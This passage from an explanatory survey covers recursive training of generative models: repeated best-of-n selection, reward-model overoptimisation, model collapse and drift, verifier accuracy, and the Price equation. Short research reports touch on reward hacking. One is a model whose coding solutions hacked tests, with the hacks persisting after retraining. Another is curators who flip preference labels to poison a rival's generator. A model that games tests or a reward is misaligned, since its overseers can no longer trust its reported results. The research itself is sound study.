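p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^(r(x)) / Z,

which is an exponential tilt. Because exponents add, t rounds multiply an output's original probability by e^(t·r(x)) before renormalising. The same distribution solves the RLHF objective when the KL penalty has a weight of 1/t. Ten rounds of retraining are therefore equivalent to optimising the score directly with a penalty one tenth as strong as for a single round.

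Users who pick the pictures they like can therefore have the same effect on a later model as a developer who optimises a score. In the wine example, if the reward model's scores represent users' preferences, the share of answer E, which sets the stain, rises from 5% to 39% after one such round, 74% after two and 90% after three. Choosing from fewer items slows this down, because a round in which users choose from K items can multiply an output's probability by at most K.

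How much a round achieves depends on how much the scores vary. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K−1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max),

where Var is the variance under the current model and r_max is the highest score the original model can reach. When K is very large, the gain is exactly the variance divided by the mean, which follows from the covariance rule for natural selection.

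Suppose two outputs are equally likely and have e^r values of 1 and 2. With K = 2, one round raises the average from 1.5 to 1.583, and the guaranteed gain is 0.0625. Once the better output has 99% of the probability, the guaranteed gain is only 0.0025, because selection has removed most of the variety it depends on.

If retraining continues indefinitely, the variance of e^r falls to zero. The model converges to the original distribution restricted to its top-scoring outputs, which keep their original proportions relative to one another. The proof requires that scores have a maximum and that the original model gives the top-scoring outputs nonzero probability. Yang and colleagues show that repeated best-of-n has the same limit. Either way, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs that the original model could already produce, so in the wine stain example it always gives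 answer E.

### Mixing in reference data

Training sets often combine selected outputs with other data. Ferbach and colleagues describe the mixture as

p_{t+1} = p_ref / (1+λ) + λ · p_t · H / (1+λ),

where p_ref is the distribution of the reference data, H is the reweighting factor for one round of choices, and λ is the ratio of selected to reference data. The reference data can come from the real world or from the original model.

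The average of e^r still ends up higher than under p_ref, but the model no longer converges to only the top-scoring outputs. If selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, the KL divergence from p_ref never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K−1)), regardless of the number of rounds. With pairwise choices and one third selected data, that limit is 0.69 nats. Midjourney generates four pictures per request, so the limit is guaranteed only if selected pictures make up less than a quarter of the data. Above a share of 1/K, the theorem gives no limit on the divergence, but the reference data still keeps every output's probability at or above 1/(1+λ) of its reference value.

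The effect of repeated selection depends on how the selected and reference distributions are mixed. Yang and colleagues study a weighted geometric average, which multiplies powers of the distributions together instead of adding them. If two outputs start equally likely and each round uses best-of-2, an equal geometric average of the selected and reference distributions makes the worse output's probability keep falling towards zero. If each round instead combines equal amounts of selected and reference data, that probability settles at 29%.

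Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained an image generator on its 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, a simulated user kept 2,500 of them, and the generator trained again. The simulated user chose images using scores from a separate classifier with 92.39% accuracy.

- When the score was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost nothing but aeroplanes after ten rounds.
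- When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely, the shares of the ten classes grew steadily more unequal. The score favoured no class by design, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.
- When two thirds of the training data were real images, the confidence score rose and then levelled off, and the class shares stayed roughly equal.

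Precision, a measure of how realistic individual images are, rose in all three experiments. In the first two, the distance between the generated and real collections also grew sharply, mostly because the class shares had become unequal. A person inspecting a few pictures at a time could therefore miss the loss of variety. The experiments used one small dataset and a simulated user, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how fast the effect would appear in a large model trained on public data.

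### Errors in a fixed score

Repeating the selection also repeats the scorer's mistakes. In the wine example, perfect retraining turns successive rounds of best-of-2 into best-of-4, best-of-8 and so on:

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Share of answer E | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.10 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.73 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 19% | 3.40 | 5.13 |
| 3 | 34% | 4.01 | 4.98 |
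| 4 | 56% | 4.48 | 3.93 |
| 5 | 81% | 4.80 | 2.34 |
| 6 | 96% | 4.96 | 1.26 |

True quality peaks after the second round and is below its starting value after the fifth, by which point the developer has drawn only ten samples per prompt. An n that is safe for a single round may therefore be unsafe when repeated in a training loop. The risk depends on the total amount of selection against the same score, which here reaches the equivalent of best-of-32 by the fifth round.

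### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can collect new human comparisons between rounds and train a new reward model on them. The new comparisons cover the outputs that the current model produces, including those that the old reward model scored too highly. In the wine example, if people recognised after two rounds that answer E was the worst and the ranking was corrected, true quality would rise from 5.13 to 6.51 in the third round, instead of falling to 4.98 under the old ranking.

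Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning from their formula for one fixed reward model, R = d · (α − β·ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If k rounds of length d/k cover the same distance, each with a new reward model, the gains add up to

k · (d/k) · (α − β·ln(d/k)) = d · (α − β·ln d) + β·d·ln k,

so refreshing the reward model adds β·d·ln k. With illustrative values of α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 5, a single reward model gives a gain of 2.99, and four reward models in succession give 4.72.

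Because of the logarithm, going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from two to four. Refreshing doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't recover the gain lost to ordinary noise in the scores. It also can't correct errors that the human judges keep making.

The estimate relies on two assumptions that Gao and colleagues didn't test. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, although later outputs may be harder to judge. It also assumes that distances measured in d add up across rounds, which they infer from how the divergence grew during their training runs. These distances don't add up in repeated best-of-n: five rounds of best-of-4 would give 15.9 nats under this assumption, but the actual divergence is 5.9. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short, so the benefit can't grow forever with k.

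### Can repeated rounds go beyond the reference model?

Selection alone can't make a model produce an output that had zero probability, but real language models give every possible text some probability. In practice, it therefore matters whether someone could have found the output by sampling the reference model a feasible number of times.

Real training changes every output through the same weights, so a model can combine what it learned from different outputs. Suppose a model picks each of the 28 characters in Dawkins's phrase independently, and each correct character adds a quarter of a point to the score. Each round of exponential tilting then multiplies the odds of the correct character at each position by e^(1/4). After 28 rounds, those odds have gone from 26 to 1 against to about 42 to 1 in favour, and the model produces the entire line 52% of the time. The model can learn the first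 letter from one selected phrase and the second from another, so it can learn to produce the line without ever having sampled it.

This example depends on credit for partial success. A checker that only passes or fails complete answers gives none, so when all the sampled answers to a problem fail, progress on that problem has to come from training on other problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models matched or overtook them when k was large. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, did introduce new reasoning patterns.

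A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Before training, a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. Training made the model more reliable on the problem it already solved fairly often, but eliminated its rare successes on the other.

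One reply, from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, especially with many attempts. When they counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept an advantage at large k.

Another reply is that the training was too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. They report that it solved some problems that the original model failed in every sampled attempt. This is evidence of a practical advance, but it doesn't prove that the original model had no chance of solving them, because a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of about 1%.

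These findings are compatible because selection can make some rare successes common and eliminate others. Whether training produces solutions that were out of practical reach depends on how well the model generalises, which the formulas for perfect retraining leave out.

### Recursive rounds compared with the same amount of data

Even when accuracy rises from round to round, the recursion may not be the cause. Later models usually train on more data, and a developer might get the same result by collecting all of that data from the original model. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the task of predicting what short Lua programs would print.

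In each round, the current model wrote programs and predicted the output of each one four times. Programs with at least one wrong prediction joined the training set, and a Lua interpreter supplied the correct outputs. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on the entire set, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. As a control, other copies of the original model trained once on programs that the original model had written and failed to predict reliably. The table gives average accuracy on a new exam of 2,340 programs.

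| Training programs | Recursive rounds | Programs from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% | – |
| 900 | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% | 14.6% |

The recursive version scored 2.1 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 4.6 points, so the result is inconclusive. The recursive version also used 57% more training steps over its three rounds. Most of the improvement came with the larger training set, regardless of which model had written the programs.

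Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the experiment added new information in every round, because the interpreter supplied correct answers to programs the model had got wrong, including some it might never have solved. When Schröder instead trained the model with rewards on its own attempts, accuracy on an earlier exam barely changed, though he considers those tests too narrow to settle the question that Yue and colleagues raised.

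The gains also did not take the model beyond what it could already do by reasoning. All the figures in the table come from direct predictions without written reasoning. When the original model could reason before answering, it got at least 47.3% of the exam right, almost three times the accuracy of the final recursive models.

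## What does recursive training do to variety and accuracy?

The formulas for repeated selection assume that each new model learns the selected distribution exactly. In practice it learns from a finite sample, so random changes from sampling, called drift, occur in every round, with or without selection.

### Drift without selection

Riis works out the effect for a very simple model that writes words independently of one another. In each round, the model writes M words, which replace a fraction α of the existing text, and the next model takes its probabilities from the result. A word with frequency p still has an expected frequency of p after the round, but its actual frequency scatters around that value with variance

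α² · p(1 − p) / M.

Nothing pulls the frequency back afterwards, so the scatter accumulates from round to round. The chance that the new text doesn't contain the word at all is

(1 − p)^M.

If a word has a probability p of one in a thousand and the model writes a thousand words, the chance that the word doesn't appear is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. For a word ten times as common, the chance is 0.004%. When new text replaces all of the old (α = 1), a missing word never returns, because the next model gives it a probability of zero. The chance that the rarer word has disappeared rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

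The word's expected frequency stays the same because the word becomes more common in the few series of models where it survives. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the text will eventually consist of a single repeated word, and each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency.

With α = 1, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, in which a population keeps a constant size and each member of a new generation copies its gene from a randomly chosen member of the old one. Gene variants that don't affect survival still become rarer or more common by chance, which is called drift. The results from biology therefore apply to text. For example, the chance that two randomly drawn words differ halves in about 0.69M rounds. In a large text, drift can eliminate the rarest words immediately but takes very long to eliminate common ones. *Rate of Model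 Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise finds that the time a series of models takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

Riis extends the analysis to models that predict each word from the few words before it. Any particular sequence of words is rarer than the words in it, so sequences disappear first, and the model has to rely on shorter contexts. In an illustration using Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, the text became increasingly generic over ten rounds of recursive training. Modern language models give every text some probability, so a word or sequence usually becomes very unlikely instead of impossible. Riis claims that the same mechanism acts on these models, but not that they follow the same equations.

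### Replacing data or accumulating it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made the problem widely known as model collapse. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on text that its predecessors had written, and found repeated phrases in the output within ten rounds. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified: the sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the distribution it learns from, and training may not find the best version of the model. Unlike drift, the last two can push every series of models in the same direction.

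Early experiments usually discarded all old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each round's output to the existing data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Error on held-out stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

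Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control that replaced the old stories with generated ones but grew the collection at the same rate. Error still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the original data helps for reasons beyond the amount of data.

They explain the difference with linear models, where each round's generated data contains fresh noise. If each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulates, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise shifts the model by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The total error is then the first model's error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the first model's.

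| Models trained | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing amount | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Riis's variance formula gives the same pattern for word frequencies. The share of new text, α, is 1/n in round n, so the variance added in each round shrinks in proportion to 1/n² and the total stays bounded.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of faces, and error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The later images still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

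Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, ask how much real data a loop needs if each round mixes a fixed set of it with generated data. They prove that retraining is stable, meaning that a model that starts close enough to the one trained on real data alone moves back towards it, if

λ · (1 + Lε/a) < 1/2.

Here λ is the ratio of generated to real data, ε measures how far the first model is from the real distribution, and L and a are constants that describe the shape of the training objective. If the first model were perfect, the condition would allow up to one generated example for every two real ones, and it allows fewer when the first model is worse.

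Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the experiments where data accumulates, error stays bounded even as the share of real data falls towards zero. They also object that the proof starts each model from its predecessor's weights, which to their knowledge no developer of a leading model does.

A model can avoid collapse even if it never trains on real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's outputs and finds that a model collapses if there is a path to it from an unstable source. In one of its examples, a model trained only on another model's outputs doesn't collapse, because that other model learns only from stable sources.

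### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern error on real data that rises catastrophically, rises without limit, or rises at all. The other five are a vanishing spread of outputs, the loss or blurring of whole categories, the loss of rare cases, the appearance of outputs the real data would never contain, and a change in how much additional data helps.

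Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Different definitions of collapse can also lead to different conclusions about the same example. Suppose each model fits a normal distribution to its predecessor's samples. The spread shrinks towards zero, while the average error grows without limit because the centre changes from model to model. A few extreme runs dominate that average. In almost every run, the spread shrinks so fast that the centre eventually converges. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens in a single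 run, since developers of large models lack the resources to average over many.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that accumulating data makes a catastrophic decline of future models unlikely, but that models will lose some rare forms, at an unknown rate. Schaeffer and one co-author, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so the group's assessment of it isn't fully independent. The argument concerns pretraining on web text, where old data stay available. A developer who fine-tunes each model only on the latest selected outputs replaces the old data instead of adding to it.

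They also estimate how long drift would take to leave only one form, by multiplying the number of samples by the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. This formula can't hold when there are very many forms, because in the Wright–Fisher model all members of a population of size M descend from one ancestor after about 2M generations on average, however varied the population was at the start. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, either estimate gives more generations of models than anyone will train. But a form that occurs once in the data still has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample of the same size, no matter how large the data are.

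### Selection acting on a drifting population

Selection improves a favoured form's chances, but drift can still eliminate it. If a form would appear once, on average, in an unselected training set, and selection raises its expected number of copies by 10% in each round, drift still eliminates it about 82% of the time. Even if selection doubles the expected number, as best-of-2 nearly does for the highest-scoring outputs, drift eliminates the form about 20% of the time. Its further rise becomes nearly certain only after it has become common.

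The effect of selection on the rest of the text depends on the criterion. Riis contrasts two rules for deciding which text enters the public record. Under descriptive publication, whatever models generate enters the record, which reflects what is already common. Normative publication rewards something else, such as correctness, quality or novelty.

Riis tests descriptive and normative publication on text made of five symbols. The basic model predicts each symbol from the two before it, and the publishing process looks two symbols further ahead. Riis measures how far the actual text diverges from what the basic model, with its short memory, would produce. Under descriptive publication, this divergence falls almost to zero within 40 rounds, leaving almost nothing in the text that a longer memory could exploit. Under normative publication, it settles at 2.57 bits (1.78 nats), out of a possible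 4.64 bits.

The second result depends heavily on its assumptions. The theorem covers rules that require structure no short-memory model can produce, so it is unsurprising that such structure survives. Text can also be highly structured without being varied. For example, a text that repeats one fixed sequence forever reaches the maximum of 4.64 bits but has no variety beyond that sequence. In the Conan Doyle illustration, a filter that favoured text the model could continue for several more words kept the model's full context in use for longer, but made the text more repetitive.

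A filter can therefore protect rare forms only if it rewards them or something that depends on them. A filter that scores one narrow quality removes variety faster than drift would. In the extreme case that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, only the top-scoring outputs remain. A filter that accepts only correct work also removes failed attempts. Riis points out that this helps later models reproduce finished proofs or programs, but leaves them without examples of how people search for a proof or fix a bug.

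### How accurate a verifier must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask when a filter that makes mistakes still improves generated data. Suppose a fraction p of generated answers is wrong, and the verifier keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct answers then outnumber wrong ones in the kept set if (1−p)·φ is greater than p·ψ, which means

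p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

In an idealised task with two possible answers and unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers provably becomes perfectly accurate if most of them are correct, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if most are wrong. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones leaves a correct majority as long as fewer than 75% of the generated answers are wrong. If 70% are wrong, for example, 56% of the kept answers are correct, which is enough in this idealised setting.

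Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a harder task, predicting the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that characterise each matrix). A model trained on 200,000 examples was right to within 1% on about 20% of new ones. A search that kept 50 candidate answers per matrix contained an accurate one 60% of the time, but the model couldn't identify it. The candidate to which it gave the highest probability was accurate only 19% of the time.

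New models trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. With verifiers that kept every accurate answer and some inaccurate ones, the new models did better than the original once the theoretical threshold reached about 0.65, which means keeping about 54% of the inaccurate answers. A verifier can therefore be quite poor and still help. The theory predicts that this change happens when the threshold reaches the original model's error rate, about 80%, so it fits this task only loosely.

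A second experiment shows that a stronger model isn't necessarily a better filter. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to summarise news articles, using an eighth of the available human summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. They then trained new copies on different selections from its summaries and scored the results by word overlap with human summaries:

- Keeping the eighth with the most overlap with the human summaries gave a better model than training on all the human summaries.
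- Keeping the summaries that Llama-2 itself found most predictable gave a better model than the original.
- Keeping those that Llama-3 found most predictable did about as well as random selection, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries.

The first selection relies on human summaries, which a developer wouldn't have for new articles. Feng and colleagues partly attribute the second selection's success to the additional articles, because the filter could choose easy ones that the original model had never trained on. Llama-3's failure fits the threshold formula, because success depends on how much more likely the filter is to keep this generator's good outputs than its bad ones. A developer can estimate this from a labelled sample before training.

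### Hostile curators

Users who choose outputs may want to harm the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. A fraction φ of users is malicious and chooses by a different score, r̃, while the others choose by the genuine score, r. If users choose among very many outputs, each round of perfect retraining gives

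p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [ (1−φ) · e^(r(x)) / A + φ · e^(r̃(x)) / B ],

where A and B are the current averages of e^r and e^r̃. Wei and Zhang prove that the average of e^r keeps rising if e^r and e^r̃ have a positive covariance. If the covariance is negative, this guarantee no longer holds.

The attack can fail even without the guarantee. Suppose two outputs have e^r values of 2 and 1, and malicious users, who make up a fraction φ of all users, reverse these values, so that the covariance is negative. Setting p_{t+1} equal to p_t shows that the better output's share settles at 100% if φ is below one third, and at 2 − 3φ otherwise. With 20% malicious users, the better output still reaches 100%, and with 40% it settles at 80%.

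An attacker can distort retraining more by choosing which preference labels to flip than by flipping the same number at random. In an experiment on the CIFAR-10 photographs, simulated users preferred the ten classes in a fixed order, with aeroplanes first. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, and a reward model picked 25,000 for retraining. Without an attack, aeroplanes became steadily more common. Flipping 20% of the preference labels at random weakened this trend and made the results vary from run to run. When an algorithm chose which 20% to flip, the generator came to produce mostly images from the least popular classes.

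After one round, the average score was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. Equal shares of all classes would give 5.5, so the attacks cancelled nearly all the benefit of selection. Mixing in real photographs moved the class shares back towards those of the real data, but not towards what users wanted. Image quality barely changed.

### Selection rules that made no detectable difference

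A filter can also change which outputs enter training without measurably changing the result. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) started several model lineages from the same copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote 160 texts about financial risk, a rule kept 80 of them, and the model trained on those. One rule kept the texts that were most predictable to a separate model. Another kept those that a classifier was least able to attribute to one particular source. A third kept texts at random.

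Armstrong measured the damage by perplexity on 200 paragraphs written by people. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. It rose by an average of 7.54 points per round under the predictability rule, 7.37 under the source rule and 7.39 under random selection. The predictability and source rules chose quite different texts, with only 36 or 37 of 80 in common, but the difference in damage between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.746).

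This doesn't show that the rules are equally good. With five lineages for each of the two main rules, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 1.5 points per round. Neither rule measured whether a text was accurate or useful, so the result is little evidence about filters that do.

### Random numbers that repeat

The theory of drift assumes that each round draws fresh random samples. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that a common software setting can violate this assumption. A program's random numbers are determined by a starting value called the seed. If a user gives vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, one seed for a batch of prompts, every reply in the batch uses the same random numbers at each position.

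To pick a token, vLLM draws a random number for each possible token and chooses the one with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a token has probability p and its number is x, its chance of winning, averaged over the other tokens' numbers, is e^(−x(1−p)/p). A token with a probability of 10% and a low draw of x = 0.05 therefore wins about 64% of the time. The effect of low draws averages out when each reply has its own draws, but when replies share draws, the favored token appears in many of them at once. Training then makes that token more probable, and if the next round uses the same seed, it gets the same low number again.

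Liu and Han separated these two conditions. In each of three rounds, a model continued 4,200 short prompts from Wikipedia, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were distinct after the third round. This share was at least 0.98 at the start in every case.

| Same random numbers for all replies? | Same in every round? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
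|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| yes | no | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| no | yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| no | no | 0.999 | 1.000 |

When the numbers were the same for all replies and in every round, one phrase ended up in almost every output. Nobody preferred that phrase, but the repeated numbers favoured it in each round, so they acted like a selection rule rather than drift. The effect didn't appear at a lower temperature of 0.7.

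Giving every reply its own seed preserved variety but not always accuracy. Five of the eight models tested changed slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three rounds. One of those three wrote strings of brackets and punctuation, and the measure of variety stayed high because every string was different.

This raises doubts about some earlier evidence of fast collapse. Liu and Han found the same seed setting in a published pipeline by Kazdan, Schaeffer and others. In one round of the pipeline's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han don't know how much this affected the published conclusions.

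### Telling drift from selection

If a phrase or style is spreading through a training loop, a developer can check whether drift or selection is responsible by running the loop several times from the same model with different seeds. Under drift, the runs diverge, but the average frequency across them stays about where it started. Under selection, the frequency moves in the same direction across runs. Suppose a phrase starts at 10% and each round uses a thousand samples. After ten rounds of drift, its frequency varies across runs around a mean of 10%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If selection instead multiplies the phrase's odds by 1.1 each round, the runs cluster around 22%.

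Each lineage needs a different random seed, because lineages with the same seed will end up with the same phrase even without selection. Under strong selection, lineages can still end up with different phrases if several outputs tie for the highest score, or if chance removes the best output from some lineages before it becomes common.

Agreement between lineages rules out pure drift, but it doesn't prove that the filter caused the change. In Armstrong's experiment, perplexity rose in every lineage, including those with random selection, so something common to all the lineages must have caused most of the damage. Liu and Han (2026) provide a clearer case in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, where they retrained eight small models for five rounds on a shared pool of the models' own texts. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per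 thousand words. In a second run with different seeds, the models' texts changed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.993, where 1 means identical directions). Independent sampling accidents wouldn't agree so closely, so although Liu and Han call the change drift, it points to a shared bias in how the models learn or generate text.

A control with random selection helps separate the effect of the filter from the other effects of retraining. It should keep the same number of outputs and use the same training and sampling settings, so that any shared bias affects both conditions equally. A consistent difference between the filtered and random lineages is then the effect of the filter.

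Developers can also check a single round without running more lineages by comparing the outputs the filter kept with all the candidates. If function words are equally common in both groups but rarer in the next model's outputs, the filter didn't favour texts with fewer of them, so the change arose in training or sampling.

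## How does selecting outputs differ from selecting things that copy themselves?

The reweighting formula, p′ = p · w, describes both filtering a model's outputs and natural selection in a herd of animals. But it leaves out whether the favoured things produce new ones, and much of what people associate with evolution depends on that.

### Picking out and breeding

Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, distinguishes two meanings of "selection". In the older one, which Price calls subset selection, someone picks part of a set, such as seven apples out of twelve. Darwin introduced the other, natural selection, in which successful animals produce offspring. The offspring are new animals, not a subset of their parents, and nobody has to do the picking.

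Price wanted one definition of selection to cover both cases. He pairs each member of the original set with a "package" that exists afterwards and may be empty. Selection has occurred if the amounts in the packages depend in a non-random way on some property of the originals. When someone takes one book from a shelf of N, one package holds the book and N − 1 are empty. Likewise, when best-of-n picks one of n outputs, one package holds the chosen output and n − 1 are empty.

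Choosing at random doesn't count as selection. Price remarks that a shopper who had bought "Selected Eggs" would object on learning that the seller had picked them at random. But selection can produce something quite unlike the original. The composer Mussorgsky set some pictures from an exhibition to music, and Price counts this as selection, with the amounts measured in bars of music. By the same reasoning, training on chosen outputs is selection, even though the outputs leave behind only changes in a model's weights.

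*The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) distinguishes subset selection from generative selection, which is Darwin's kind. In subset selection, the environment is more likely to eliminate some members of a population than others. For example, a wolverine that catches the slowest reindeer raises the herd's average speed, but no survivor runs faster than before. In generative selection, some members leave more copies of themselves than others, and the copying introduces new variants. If the surviving reindeer breed, some of their calves may outrun every reindeer in the original herd.

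Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that only generative selection can continue indefinitely. Subset selection shrinks the set each time. If predators halved a herd of 1,000 reindeer ten times and no calves were born, about one would remain. Generative selection can continue because imperfect copying keeps replacing the variety that selection removes.

Best-of-n is subset selection, but a developer can run it forever because the model supplies a fresh set of outputs for every query. Hodgson and Knudsen say subset selection needs this kind of outside replenishment. Each new set is no better than the last, so the process can go on without making progress.

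Their argument also depends on copying being imperfect. In the perfect retraining that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, selection eliminates the variation in scores and then stops. Even a process that continues indefinitely need not improve anything, since, as Hodgson and Knudsen point out, a wolverine could equally well kill the fastest reindeer.

### The Price equation

Price also found an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population. In the form used by Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it is

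Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz).

It compares a population of "parents" with a population of "offspring", each of which belongs to one parent.

- z is a parent's value for some trait, such as height, and Δz̄ is the change in the average value from the parents to the offspring.
- w is a parent's relative fitness, the same factor as in the reweighting formula. It averages 1.
- Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait across the parents, is the selection term. It is the part of the change that Frank's rule describes.
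- Δz is the average value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value. E(w · Δz) is the average of this difference, weighted by fitness. This is the transmission term.

The proof starts with the average of z among the offspring, which equals the average of w · (z + Δz) over the parents. Subtracting the parents' average of z leaves the average of w · z minus the average of z, plus the average of w · Δz. Because w averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z.

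In best-of-n, the "offspring" is the chosen output itself, so Δz is zero and the covariance is the whole change, as *The Price Equation Program* shows. Suppose the two draws for the wine-stain prompt are answers B and D, with true qualities of 4 and 8. Best-of-2 keeps D, so w is 2 for D and 0 for B. The covariance is (2 × 8 + 0 × 4)/2 − 6 = 2, which is the rise from the pair's average of 6 to D's 8. The average rise over all possible pairs of draws is the 0.82 found earlier.

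The transmission term is usually not zero in a round of training. Suppose a model trains on the best-of-2 outputs and learns their proportions exactly, but its version of answer D omits the warning about drying the shirt, lowering D's quality from 8 to 6. The selection term is still 0.82. Answer D makes up 18% of the selected outputs, so the transmission term is 0.18 × (−2) = −0.36. Average quality therefore rises by only 0.46, from 3.75 to 4.21.

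This example assumes that each new output descends from one old output. In real training, outputs can't be paired this way, because every training example affects the weights that produce every later output. A developer can still separate selection from transmission by comparing averages for the candidates, the kept outputs and the new model's outputs. Selection is the change from the candidates to the kept outputs, and transmission is the change from the kept outputs to the new model's outputs.

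Azarbal and colleagues' experiment with hacked coding tests shows how much the second change can matter. About 28% of the model's solutions were hacks, and selection left none in the training set, so every hack the retrained model produced came from transmission.

Because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms, it holds for any pair of populations and predicts nothing by itself. Gardner reports that some critics compare it to a footballer's remark that the team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. He replies that this is exactly what someone learning the game needs to know, and he values the equation as a definition of selection. The fact that the equation fits both a sampler and a species is no evidence that the two will develop alike.

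### What natural selection requires

Evolution by natural selection has stricter conditions. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* quotes a well-known list that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970:

1. Variation: individuals differ.
2. Differential reproduction: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

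*Natural Selection beyond Life?* defines heritable differences as the part of the differences among individuals that comes from differences among their parents. Suppose a breeder mates dogs whose average height is 10 centimetres above their generation's, and their puppies grow up to average 5 centimetres taller than that generation. In the Price equation, selection contributes +10 and transmission −5. If height weren't heritable, transmission would contribute −10, and the puppies would be no taller on average than the previous generation.

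Best-of-n is in that position from one query to the next, because every query starts from the same model.

Outputs sampled separately from one model resemble one another, but this is not heredity, because none is a copy of another. Hodgson and Knudsen set three conditions for calling something a copy: the source must help to cause it, it must be like the source, and the information that makes them alike must come from the source. Two separately sampled outputs meet only the second condition. Their likeness comes from the model, as the likeness between two bolts comes from their mould.

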